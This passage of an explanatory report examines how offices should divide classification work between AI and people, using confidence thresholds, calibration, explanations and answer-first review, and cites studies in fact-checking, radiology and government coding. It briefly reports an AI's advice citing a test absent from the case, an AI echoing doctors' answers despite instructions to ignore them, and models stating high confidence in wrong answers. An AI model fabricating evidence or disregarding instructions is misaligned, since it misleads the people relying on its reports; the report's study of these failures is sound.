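| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
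| Best division of the work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would examine 139 of every 1,000 statements, and the final record would gain only three or four correct answers. Most of those 139 statements lie near the edge of the uncertain range, where people do only slightly better than the AI. Having a person decide every case with Sol's help would be 3.4 points worse than full automation. With GPT-4o, the same arrangement was slightly better than full automation.

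Participants never saw Sol's probabilities, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to "90%" from Sol as they did to "90%" from GPT-4o. Sol is probably also more accurate than the table shows, because when the researchers inspected 20 of its apparent errors, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database. Still, the direction of the change is clear enough to act on. When an office upgrades its model, it should recalculate which cases go to people and expect to send them fewer cases.

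### An invented example with three confidence bands

Suppose the AI in the earlier example still gets 80 of the 1,000 incidents wrong, but also gives a calibrated probability that each incident is reportable. The compliance office sorts the incidents into three bands. The low band has 700 incidents with an average probability of 2%, so 14 of them are reportable. The middle band has 200, with probabilities all below 50% and averaging 30%, so 60 are reportable. The high band has 100, averaging 94%, so 94 are reportable and 6 are not.

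Without human review, the AI would enter "No" in the low and middle bands and "Yes" in the high band. Suppose the office has also tested its officers on similar incidents and expects the errors in the last column.

| Band | Errors if automatic | Errors if officers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Low (700 incidents) | 14 missed reports | 29 (8 missed reports, 21 needless ones) |
| Middle (200 incidents) | 60 missed reports | 34 (6 missed reports, 28 needless ones) |
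| High (100 incidents) | 6 needless reports | 7 (4 missed reports, 3 needless ones) |

Full automation produces 80 errors, and having officers decide every incident produces 70. Automating the low and high bands and giving the middle band to officers produces 54. At three minutes an incident, this takes officers 10 hours instead of 50.

### The same example when a missed report does ten times the harm

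If a needless report counts as one unit of harm and a missed report as ten, the more likely answer is no longer always the less harmful one, so the calculation has to include both possible automatic answers.

| Band | Harm if always "No" | Harm if always "Yes" | Harm if officers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 140 | 686 | 101 |
| Middle | 600 | 140 | 88 |
| High | 940 | 6 | 43 |

Officers are now the better choice for the low band. They make twice as many errors there as the AI does, but most of their errors are needless reports, and they find six reportable incidents that the AI would have left unreported. The new division reduces total harm from 234 units to 195. It also takes the officers another 35 hours, or nearly six hours for each extra incident found. An office might consider that time worthwhile for an unreported injury but not for a late form. If it can't spare the time, it could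 send officers only the incidents nearest the top of the low band.

If no officer were available, the office should report all 200 incidents in the middle band, although 140 of them don't need reporting. In general, if a missed report is *k* times as harmful as a needless one, the automatic answer should be "Yes" whenever *x* is above 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 10, that is about 9%. Automation then does the most expected harm on incidents with a probability of around 9%, which an office using ordinary confidence scores would have counted among the safest to automate.

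The tenfold figure is invented, but an office can sometimes infer a ratio from its experts' decisions. Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities that radiologists reported with their decisions to recommend treatment or follow-up. The typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which puts the threshold at one third. The researchers then added $10 for the radiologist's time on each patient and worked out who should look for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. If a missed finding cost less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. However high the researchers set that cost, radiologists had a role in only about half the cases, and in most of those they did better without seeing the AI's prediction.

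Officers who know how harmful missed reports are will probably report more readily, which changes their error rates. The office should therefore test them under the instructions they will work with.

### How two US agencies set their thresholds

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics converts employers' descriptions of workplace injuries into standard codes. Its software assigns a code when its confidence passes a threshold, and people code the rest. The bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* says the software assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014 and about 85% of all codes by 2019.

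In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the Bureau's economist Alexander Measure explains how to choose the threshold. A panel of experts recoded 1,000 cases to establish the right answers. For each possible threshold from 0 to 100%, the office takes the software's code for cases above the threshold and the ordinary human code for cases below it, and counts how many match the experts' codes. It keeps the threshold with the most matches. This is simpler than estimating *V*(*x*), and it suits an office whose staff will classify the uncertain cases without seeing an AI answer.

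The State Department uses a model with two thresholds to decide which old diplomatic cables to declassify. According to a presentation hosted by the National Academies, the model's confidence differed between "declassify" and "exempt", so a single cut-off would have treated the two decisions unevenly. People review the cables that fall between the thresholds, along with a random selection of the others. Government Executive (2023) reports that this reduced the manual work by up to 63%, and that the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers on about 96% of more than 78,000 cables from 1997.

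That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The U.S. Department of State's *State AI Pilot Results* (2024) says the department trained the model on reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers had routinely withheld a kind of cable they should have released, the model would have learned to withhold it too, and would still have agreed with the reviewers.

### What the method needs

To measure accuracy, an office needs cases with known answers. Fact-checkers can look up answers in a database, but a compliance office may learn the truth only about the incidents it reports, because nobody rechecks the ones it decides not to report. The radiology researchers had a similar problem because many chest conditions have no definitive test, so they used the average judgement of five experienced specialists as their standard. An office can do the same with its best people, provided they don't see the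 AI's answers.

The office will need roughly 250 to 400 such cases in each band to estimate accuracy to within five percentage points. Even that isn't enough to measure rare errors. In the invented low band, 300 incidents would include only about six reportable ones, too few to estimate how many the officers miss. The office would have to add known reportable incidents from its old files and adjust for them when it calculated the totals.

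The probabilities must also be calibrated, and raw confidence scores may not be. Calibrating them is fairly easy with enough cases whose correct answers are known. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group. Sol gave its probabilities in words and often seemed to round them, which made them less precise than GPT-4o's underlying scores.

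Calibration lasts only while the cases stay similar. In 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent every injury report that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, because the software had never seen such cases. After the Bureau retrained the software on them, the share coded automatically rose to about 92%. It fell to 81% in 2023, when a new coding scheme was introduced that some of the old training examples didn't fit. A confidence threshold wouldn't necessarily have flagged the Covid cases, since software can assign high confidence to a wrong code when a case is new. Measure recommends holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing.

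People's accuracy can also change over time. Participants in the second stage of the fact-checking experiment scored 1.2 points lower than those in the first, only two months later and under the same policy. The participants were members of the public judging politically neutral statements, so an office should use the same method to measure its own curve rather than reuse the thresholds of 33% and 69%.

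### What accuracy leaves out

The method can take account of anything an office can measure, such as staff time. But a comparison of accuracy won't reveal four reasons to have people classify some cases without an AI answer.

For some categories, competent people can disagree about the right answer, such as whether a customer is "vulnerable" or a complaint is "serious", and then there is no answer key from which to calculate *V*(*x*). AI suggestions can settle such disagreements without anyone noticing. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes. Five workers tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. On 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York, workers who saw no suggestions chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81%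 to 87% for workers who saw its suggestions.

The suggestions would have changed what a health department learned from those conversations. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination, appearing in four excerpts. It appeared in 19 when workers saw the suggestions as text. The suggestions saved no time, though workers who saw them felt more confident in their answers. The workers had no special expertise, and specialists might stick more firmly to their own interpretations.

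The same experiment shows why an office needs some labels that the AI has not influenced. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing labels and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had, although its answers were the same. An office that judges its AI by how often reviewers confirm its suggestions will likewise overestimate the AI's accuracy. If the office also calibrates the AI's probabilities on those confirmations, it will set its thresholds too leniently and automate cases that it shouldn't.

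Rare and serious classes need separate treatment because they can have little effect on overall accuracy. If one incident in 1,000 is a serious data breach, an AI that never identifies one can still be right 99.9% of the time. *Bayesian decision support for coding occupational injury data*, which used injury reports from 2011, notes that automatic coders do well on common categories but often struggle with rare ones, so some manual coding has to continue. Having people classify every case would not solve this, since they miss rare cases too. The Bureau's approach to Covid is more promising because it uses a simple rule to pick out likely cases and send them to a person, whatever the AI's confidence. A compliance office could do this for any incident that mentions a hospital or a stolen laptop.

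Finally, the office may have to explain its decision to someone, and an officer who only confirmed the AI's answer may be unable to do so. For a decision that takes away someone's benefit or licence, this can justify human classification even if it is slightly less accurate. The law also sometimes requires a person to be involved.

### Reasons not to rely on people

Human classification is expensive, and impossible at some volumes. The U.S. Department of State describes purely human review of its cables as "unsustainable" because their number keeps growing. Delay can also do harm. A compliance office that reads every incident from scratch may find a serious one three weeks late, behind several hundred trivial ones.

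The Bureau's software was more accurate in all five fields than its existing process, in which regional and national reviewers checked the coders' work. The software got 74.3% of occupations right, against 68.3% for the human process, and 61.7% of injury events, against 52.2%. People are also inconsistent. In the radiology experiment, accuracy varied widely from one radiologist to another, so a patient's diagnosis depended partly on who read the X-ray. An office can reduce this variation by having several people classify each case, but it then has to pay all of them.

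These costs are a good reason to reserve human-determined classification for the cases that need it. They are a weaker reason to use AI-assisted classification, which also takes a person's time on every case. In the radiology experiment, seeing the AI's predictions made readings about 4% slower.

### Matching cases to arrangements

The rows below are roughly in order of priority, and an office can use the first one that fits a case. For example, a serious incident of an unfamiliar kind should go to a person even if the AI's confidence is 99%.

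| Kind of case | Arrangement | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample for testing the AI and setting thresholds | Human-determined | Nobody who labels the sample should see the AI's answers |
| New, or rare and grave | Human-determined | Use a rule to pick out these cases, since the AI's confidence may be misleading |
| Contested category | Human-determined, ideally by several people | Record disagreements |
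| Someone is owed reasons for a serious decision | Human-determined | The reasons should come from the person who decided |
| A person must decide, but there are too many cases to classify unaided | AI-assisted | Compare accuracy with and without the AI's help |
| The AI finds evidence that staff would otherwise miss | AI-assisted | Show the evidence, and check that accuracy improves |
| The AI is confident, and automation does less expected harm than staff would | Automatic | Label the record as automatic, and recheck after any change in the model, the rules or the cases |
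| The AI is uncertain, and staff do measurably better | Human-determined | Showing the AI's probability may add nothing |
| The AI is uncertain, and staff do no better | Automatic, with the less harmful answer | Collect more information first if a mistake would be serious |

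## Deciding what the AI fills in and when the reviewer sees it

When a person classifies a record with the AI's help, the office still has to choose what the AI shows and when. The compliance officer sees only a "No" before she has read the incident. The software could add reasons, a probability or a quotation from the email. It could also give arguments for "Yes" as well as "No", leave the field empty, or show its answer only after she has entered her own.

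### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

If the AI gives only an answer, a reviewer has nothing to check except the case itself. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw only a suggested category, and they failed to correct most of the wrong ones. In experiments, adding the AI's reasons has sometimes helped people spot a wrong answer because the reason for it was bad. At other times, it has made people more confident without making them more accurate.

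*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. In one experiment, people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with suggestions from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that six suggestions were right and four were wrong. Each row of the table describes a different group of 20 people.

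| Shown with the suggested answer | Accepted right suggestions | Corrected wrong suggestions | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Only the group that saw the explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60%, but it still left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected.

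The ranking was reversed on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. People who saw AI-written explanations corrected 16% of wrong suggestions, and people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The groups were again small, the difference could be due to chance, and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI systems. Still, one plausible reason for a reversal is that readers can check an explanation of a logic question against a short text, line by line, while a verbal account of a pattern is hard to compare with the pattern itself.

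In a third experiment, 27 people solved such puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. An explanation's length alone may have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

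In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. Those who saw only a diagnosis scored 5.0 points higher than those without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

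Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their figures give this little support. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning repeated its diagnosis about 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis (25% to 31%). GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it had to reason step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where its answers were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. A regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning, so it may have helped in some other way, perhaps by persuading radiologists to accept right answers.

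*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises similar results from experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile.

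### Showing the passage an answer rests on

A quotation from the record, with a link to where it appears, is about the easiest kind of reason to check. The court-filing tool described earlier cited its evidence this way, and the people who used it made fewer errors and worked faster.

Requiring the software to link each fact to a source document can also reveal when cited evidence does not exist. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the cases from the trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. The patient had the symptoms and antibodies of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The flawed advice suggested ALS instead and cited an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that was not in the case. A doctor reading a fluent paragraph might assume that the test was in the file. If the software had been required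 to link every fact to a document, it could not have done so for the electromyogram.

Marking the evidence is not enough if the reviewer can't tell whether the AI interpreted it correctly. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore it. The highlighting showed which part of the image affected the prediction, but the clinicians still had to interpret that part themselves.

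Quotations are less useful against a wrong "No", because the AI cannot quote a passage it did not find. The form could instead list each condition that makes an incident reportable and show the closest passage for each, or "nothing found". If the form showed "nothing found" next to "loss of personal data", the officer would know what to look for in the email. Language models checking clinical notes found more omissions when they worked through a list of facts this way, but an office would have to test whether the layout helps its own staff.

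### Offering rival answers

Doctors are taught to list several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on the first one too soon. An AI can do the same for a reviewer by giving its two best answers and an argument for each, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, this format failed to help people on the questions the AI had got wrong. Participants tended to fix on whichever answer came first, and they discounted the second even when it was correct.

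Spitzer and colleagues gave one group of radiologists a ranked list of five diagnoses from GPT-4, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as those who saw only a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was wrong on slightly different cases in the two formats, which may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

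Both experiments ranked the answers, so people could see which one the AI favoured. An office could instead present the arguments for "Yes" and "No" in random order, with no ranking and no answer selected. This should weaken the anchor, but it would also make a clear case look evenly balanced and could lead reviewers to reject more right answers. This format seems best suited to contested categories, where the reviewer needs to weigh two readings anyway.

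### Showing how confident the AI is

A probability is quick to read and might direct reviewers' attention to the doubtful cases, but a high number can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, and the type of explanation did not affect their confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, though the quality of the explanation changed this considerably.

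*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the exact phrase.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more conspicuous nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the doctors could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light.

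Under the trial's registered plan, published by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. That effect seems substantial, given that flawed advice lowered scores by 11.6 points in the same team's earlier trial with 44 doctors. The cues also take hardly any time to read.

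However, the score covers all six cases and several aspects of reasoning, so we can't tell from it how many wrong diagnoses the doctors rejected. We also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure. A bigger problem for an office is that the researchers planted the errors. A model may easily detect a mistake inserted into its advice but rate its own mistake as likely to be correct, and other models may make the same mistake. More of the wrong suggestions could therefore carry a green light in daily use than in the trial.

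Before showing staff the light, an office can test it on a sample of cases with known answers and count how many of the AI's wrong answers turn red. If most of them do, it may be better to send the red cases to staff without any suggestion than to show them a doubtful answer with a warning.

### How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

A confidence display is only as useful as the numbers in it. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They graded the results with the Brier score, which is the average of

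(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would expect to score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score among the models, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser would. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, scoring 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. It gave almost every answer a probability either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, the kind an office might well choose for many records.

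Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested later models on finance and insurance material. On a chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had tied for first in *ConfidenceBench*, stated 98% and was right 84% of the time.

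Even if a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average, it may not help a reviewer find errors. If a model states 97% confidence in every answer and is right 97% of the time, it is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 3% are wrong. Recalibration can't fix this, because every answer has the same score. Sánchez found a similar problem when models had to search a folder of mostly irrelevant documents. They were right 67.5% to 80.5% of the time and stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini's confidence was also distributed similarly across right and wrong answers. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

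An office should check that the AI's confidence is accurate on average and compare its confidence on right answers with its confidence on wrong ones. If the two distributions look alike, the office should not show reviewers the confidence score.

AI developers say they want their models to be open about uncertainty. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated about their confidence and not to encourage reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does, and prefers no answer to a wrong one. These documents set goals for training and are not evidence of how a particular model performs on a particular form. The form can also hide uncertainty that the model expressed. For example, if a model's answer is "probably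 not reportable, though the email is ambiguous" and the software copies only the category, the officer sees "No".

### Leaving the field blank

A blank field removes both the default and the anchor, so the reviewer has to classify the case herself. Leaving the field blank in uncertain cases loses little accuracy, since seeing the AI's output on such cases barely improved fact-checkers' accuracy. In the earlier example with three confidence bands, the 200 cases in the middle band contained 60 of the AI's 80 errors, so leaving those fields blank would keep three-quarters of the wrong suggestions off the screen.

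The other 20 errors would remain, including 14 reportable incidents that the AI had marked "No" with high confidence. A reviewer who learns that the AI leaves doubtful fields blank may look less closely at the ones it fills in. So the office should measure the catch rate on filled fields again after introducing blanks.

The AI could also leave an answer blank for reasons other than low stated confidence. In Sánchez's document test, models had to answer once they reached a search limit. When the evidence was buried among other documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the limit on a fifth of the questions. It got 44% of those right, compared with 88% of the rest. Leaving those answers blank would have removed 14 of its 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 reached the limit on more than half the questions and still got 72% of those right, so the same rule would have discarded many good answers. For the compliance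 office, an attachment that would not open might be a better reason for a blank than a stated confidence of 60%.

The AI can also fill in part of a form. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a method in which the AI divided each question into smaller ones, passed those it was unsure about to people, and combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 10 to 25 percentage points on three sets of questions, but fell sharply on a set of hard science questions. It did not change when the task was to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving deceptively. In that task, the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and not about the deception. An office that tries this method should take its list of smaller questions from the reporting rule instead of letting the AI write it.

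### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

The software can also delay the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers form their own view before relying on the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) made the idea well known among designers of AI tools. Its experiment with 199 people compared three such steps with ordinary AI suggestions and explanations. Some participants decided first and could then revise, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these steps significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. They worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

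*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) describes two experiments in which people judged defendants accused of various crimes and received an AI's assessment either before or after giving their own. Wrong AI assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them first.

Later studies with doctors give less reason to have the person answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US doctors work through written cases with a customised GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing it. In both groups, the AI also compared its view with the doctor's. Doctors scored 75% before seeing any AI output, 82% after revising and 85% when the AI went first. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, but the AI-first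 group scored a significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored 87%, so the trial mostly measured how well doctors used good advice.

It also exposed a flaw in the setup. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was apparently repeating the doctors' answers, although it had been instructed to disregard them. If the compliance officer answers first, the software should run the AI on the incident and store the result beforehand, so that her answer can't influence it.

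### The heart-sound experiment

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what happens when an AI gradually fails (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half classified each sound on their own, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

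All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

As the AI got worse, the participants' final accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't help overall. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. There were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the rates at which participants caught the AI's errors.

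The initial answers of participants who answered first were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so their ability to classify heart sounds had not declined. They lost accuracy when they revised those answers. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system.

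### Why the results differ

The evidence that answering first does harm is weaker than the two percentages make it look. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7 points, so on its own it could easily be due to chance. The failure to find any overall benefit is more informative, because the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a fairly small effect.

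A reviewer's initial answer can protect her from automation bias only if she trusts it. In the heart-sound experiment, participants became less confident in their initial answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were as accurate as before, and their trust in the AI declined more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. In the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer.

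The evidence a reviewer can use to settle a disagreement with the AI probably matters too. A doctor who heard a murmur and then saw the AI's label "normal" could only replay the same recording, but a compliance officer can go back to the email and find the sentence that mentions a customer's passport number. Cognitive forcing is therefore more promising for classifications based on documents and written rules than for those that depend on a trained ear or eye. This is an inference from a few quite different experiments. An office with enough records could test it by randomly assigning whether reviewers see the AI's suggestion before or after making their own judgment.

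### Using a third person to settle disagreements

When a reviewer answers first and then sees the AI's answer, she has to judge between her own answer and the AI's. The office can instead keep both answers and send any disagreement to a third person. This is the independent verification that statistical offices have long used, with an AI in place of one of the clerks.

Suppose that, as before, the AI gets 80 of 1,000 incidents wrong. Suppose also that officers working without it get 70 wrong, and that the third person settles 90% of disagreements correctly. The number of errors left depends heavily on whether the AI and the officers get the same incidents wrong.

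| | If their errors are unrelated | If officers also get half of the AI's 80 errors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nobody notices | about 6 | 40 |
| Disagreements to settle | about 139 | 70 |
| Disagreements settled wrongly | about 14 | 7 |
| Total errors | about 20 | 47 |

In the earlier example, careful review of pre-filled answers left about 60 errors. Independent classification leaves fewer errors in both columns, but only slightly fewer if the same incidents confuse both the officers and the AI. Shared errors seem to be common. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people answered about half of all questions correctly, but only about 29% of those the AI got wrong. The disputed cases are also likely to be harder than average, so a third person may settle fewer than 90% of them correctly.

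The third person should see the two answers without knowing which came from the AI, since people can be worse at correcting an error when they know a machine made it. The third person also needs the whole file, because two short answers would give them little to judge by.

This arrangement would have helped in the heart-sound experiment. Whenever a participant was initially right and the AI was wrong, the case would have gone to someone else instead of prompting the participant to reconsider. Disagreements would also have risen sharply as the AI failed, and a supervisor tracking them would have had a better chance of noticing the failure than the participants did.

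### When the extra time is worth paying

In Everett's trial, doctors who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap widened from 57 to 92 seconds, or about 15%. The percentage increase could be much larger in an office where reviewers now spend only a few seconds on each pre-filled answer, because they would have to start reading the records to answer first.

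Suppose answering first added one minute per record and raised the catch rate from 60% to 70%. For the 1,000 incidents, it would take the office almost 17 extra hours to correct eight more errors, or about two hours per error. If the catch rate improved no more than it did in the heart-sound experiment, that time would be wasted. The office should therefore try answering first on a few hundred records before changing the form for everyone.

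The office should also consider whether the reviewer needs to see the AI's answer at all. For example, it might ask officers to read the 700 low-band incidents, all of which the AI answered "No", in case some are reportable. Showing that answer can't help an officer find a missed report, and may lead her to drop one she has found. It might also lead her to drop a few needless reports, but if a missed report does ten times the harm of a needless one, showing the answer helps overall only if she drops more than ten needless reports for each required one she loses. For these incidents, the software can hide the "No" while the AI still points out relevant passages.

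Showing the AI's answer after the reviewer has entered her own makes more sense when it could reveal something she overlooked and she can check it against the file. For example, an officer might enter "No" for an incident and then learn that the AI marked it "Yes" because of a hospital visit mentioned on page six of an attachment. She can check that page in less than a minute. If the AI agrees with her, the software can save her answer and open the next record, so she spends extra time only on disagreements.

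## Designing the form for accepting and rejecting suggestions

Accepting the AI's answer and rejecting it seldom take the same amount of work. The officer can accept the "No" with one click, but to reject it she may have to pick another category, type a reason or get her supervisor's approval. Even when each takes one click, a "Yes" may commit her to forty minutes of writing a report for the regulator, which gives her a motive to prefer "No" before she has opened the email.

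### How unequal effort steers decisions

A simple model shows what the extra work does. Let *p* be the probability, in the officer's own judgement, that the AI's "No" is wrong. Let *h* be how much a wrong entry matters to her, and *c* the extra trouble of rejecting the suggestion, in the same units. Accepting has an expected cost of *p* × *h*, and rejecting has one of (1 − *p*) × *h* + *c*. She does better to reject when

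*p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*h*)

If rejecting the AI's suggested "No" is no more trouble than accepting it, a reviewer rejects it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the extra trouble is half as bad to her as a wrong entry, she has to be 75% sure the "No" is wrong before she rejects it. If the extra trouble is as bad as a wrong entry, she never rejects it.

The extra work of rejecting a suggestion makes the officer reject fewer wrong suggestions. It also makes her reject fewer right ones, because some of the weaker objections she drops would have been mistaken. In the model, even a small nuisance can have a large effect if wrong entries matter little to her, and an officer who never hears about her mistakes may care less about them than her employer does.

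The model leaves out the reviewer's choice of how hard to look. If finding a problem creates work, she has less reason to look for one. Survey researchers have long seen something similar in interviews, where people say "yes" less often once they learn that it brings follow-up questions. Beck and colleagues expected people who check AI suggestions to do the same.

### The emissions-report experiment

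The researchers tested this on 2,784 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant checked ten tables from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. A sentence above each table suggested a figure, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain.) Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect, with the rules for a valid figure shown at the bottom of the screen. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made with the same kind of table.

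They randomly varied three features of the task, which gave eight groups:

- Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were all right for half the participants and all wrong for the rest.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they came in the top 10% for accuracy.

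The researchers scored the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. They measured the share of suggestions each participant handled correctly, the number of corrections, and the rates of undercorrection and overcorrection.

Participants who had to type a value made fewer corrections. As expected, they accepted more of the wrong suggestions, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones, so the total number of mistakes was about the same. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task.

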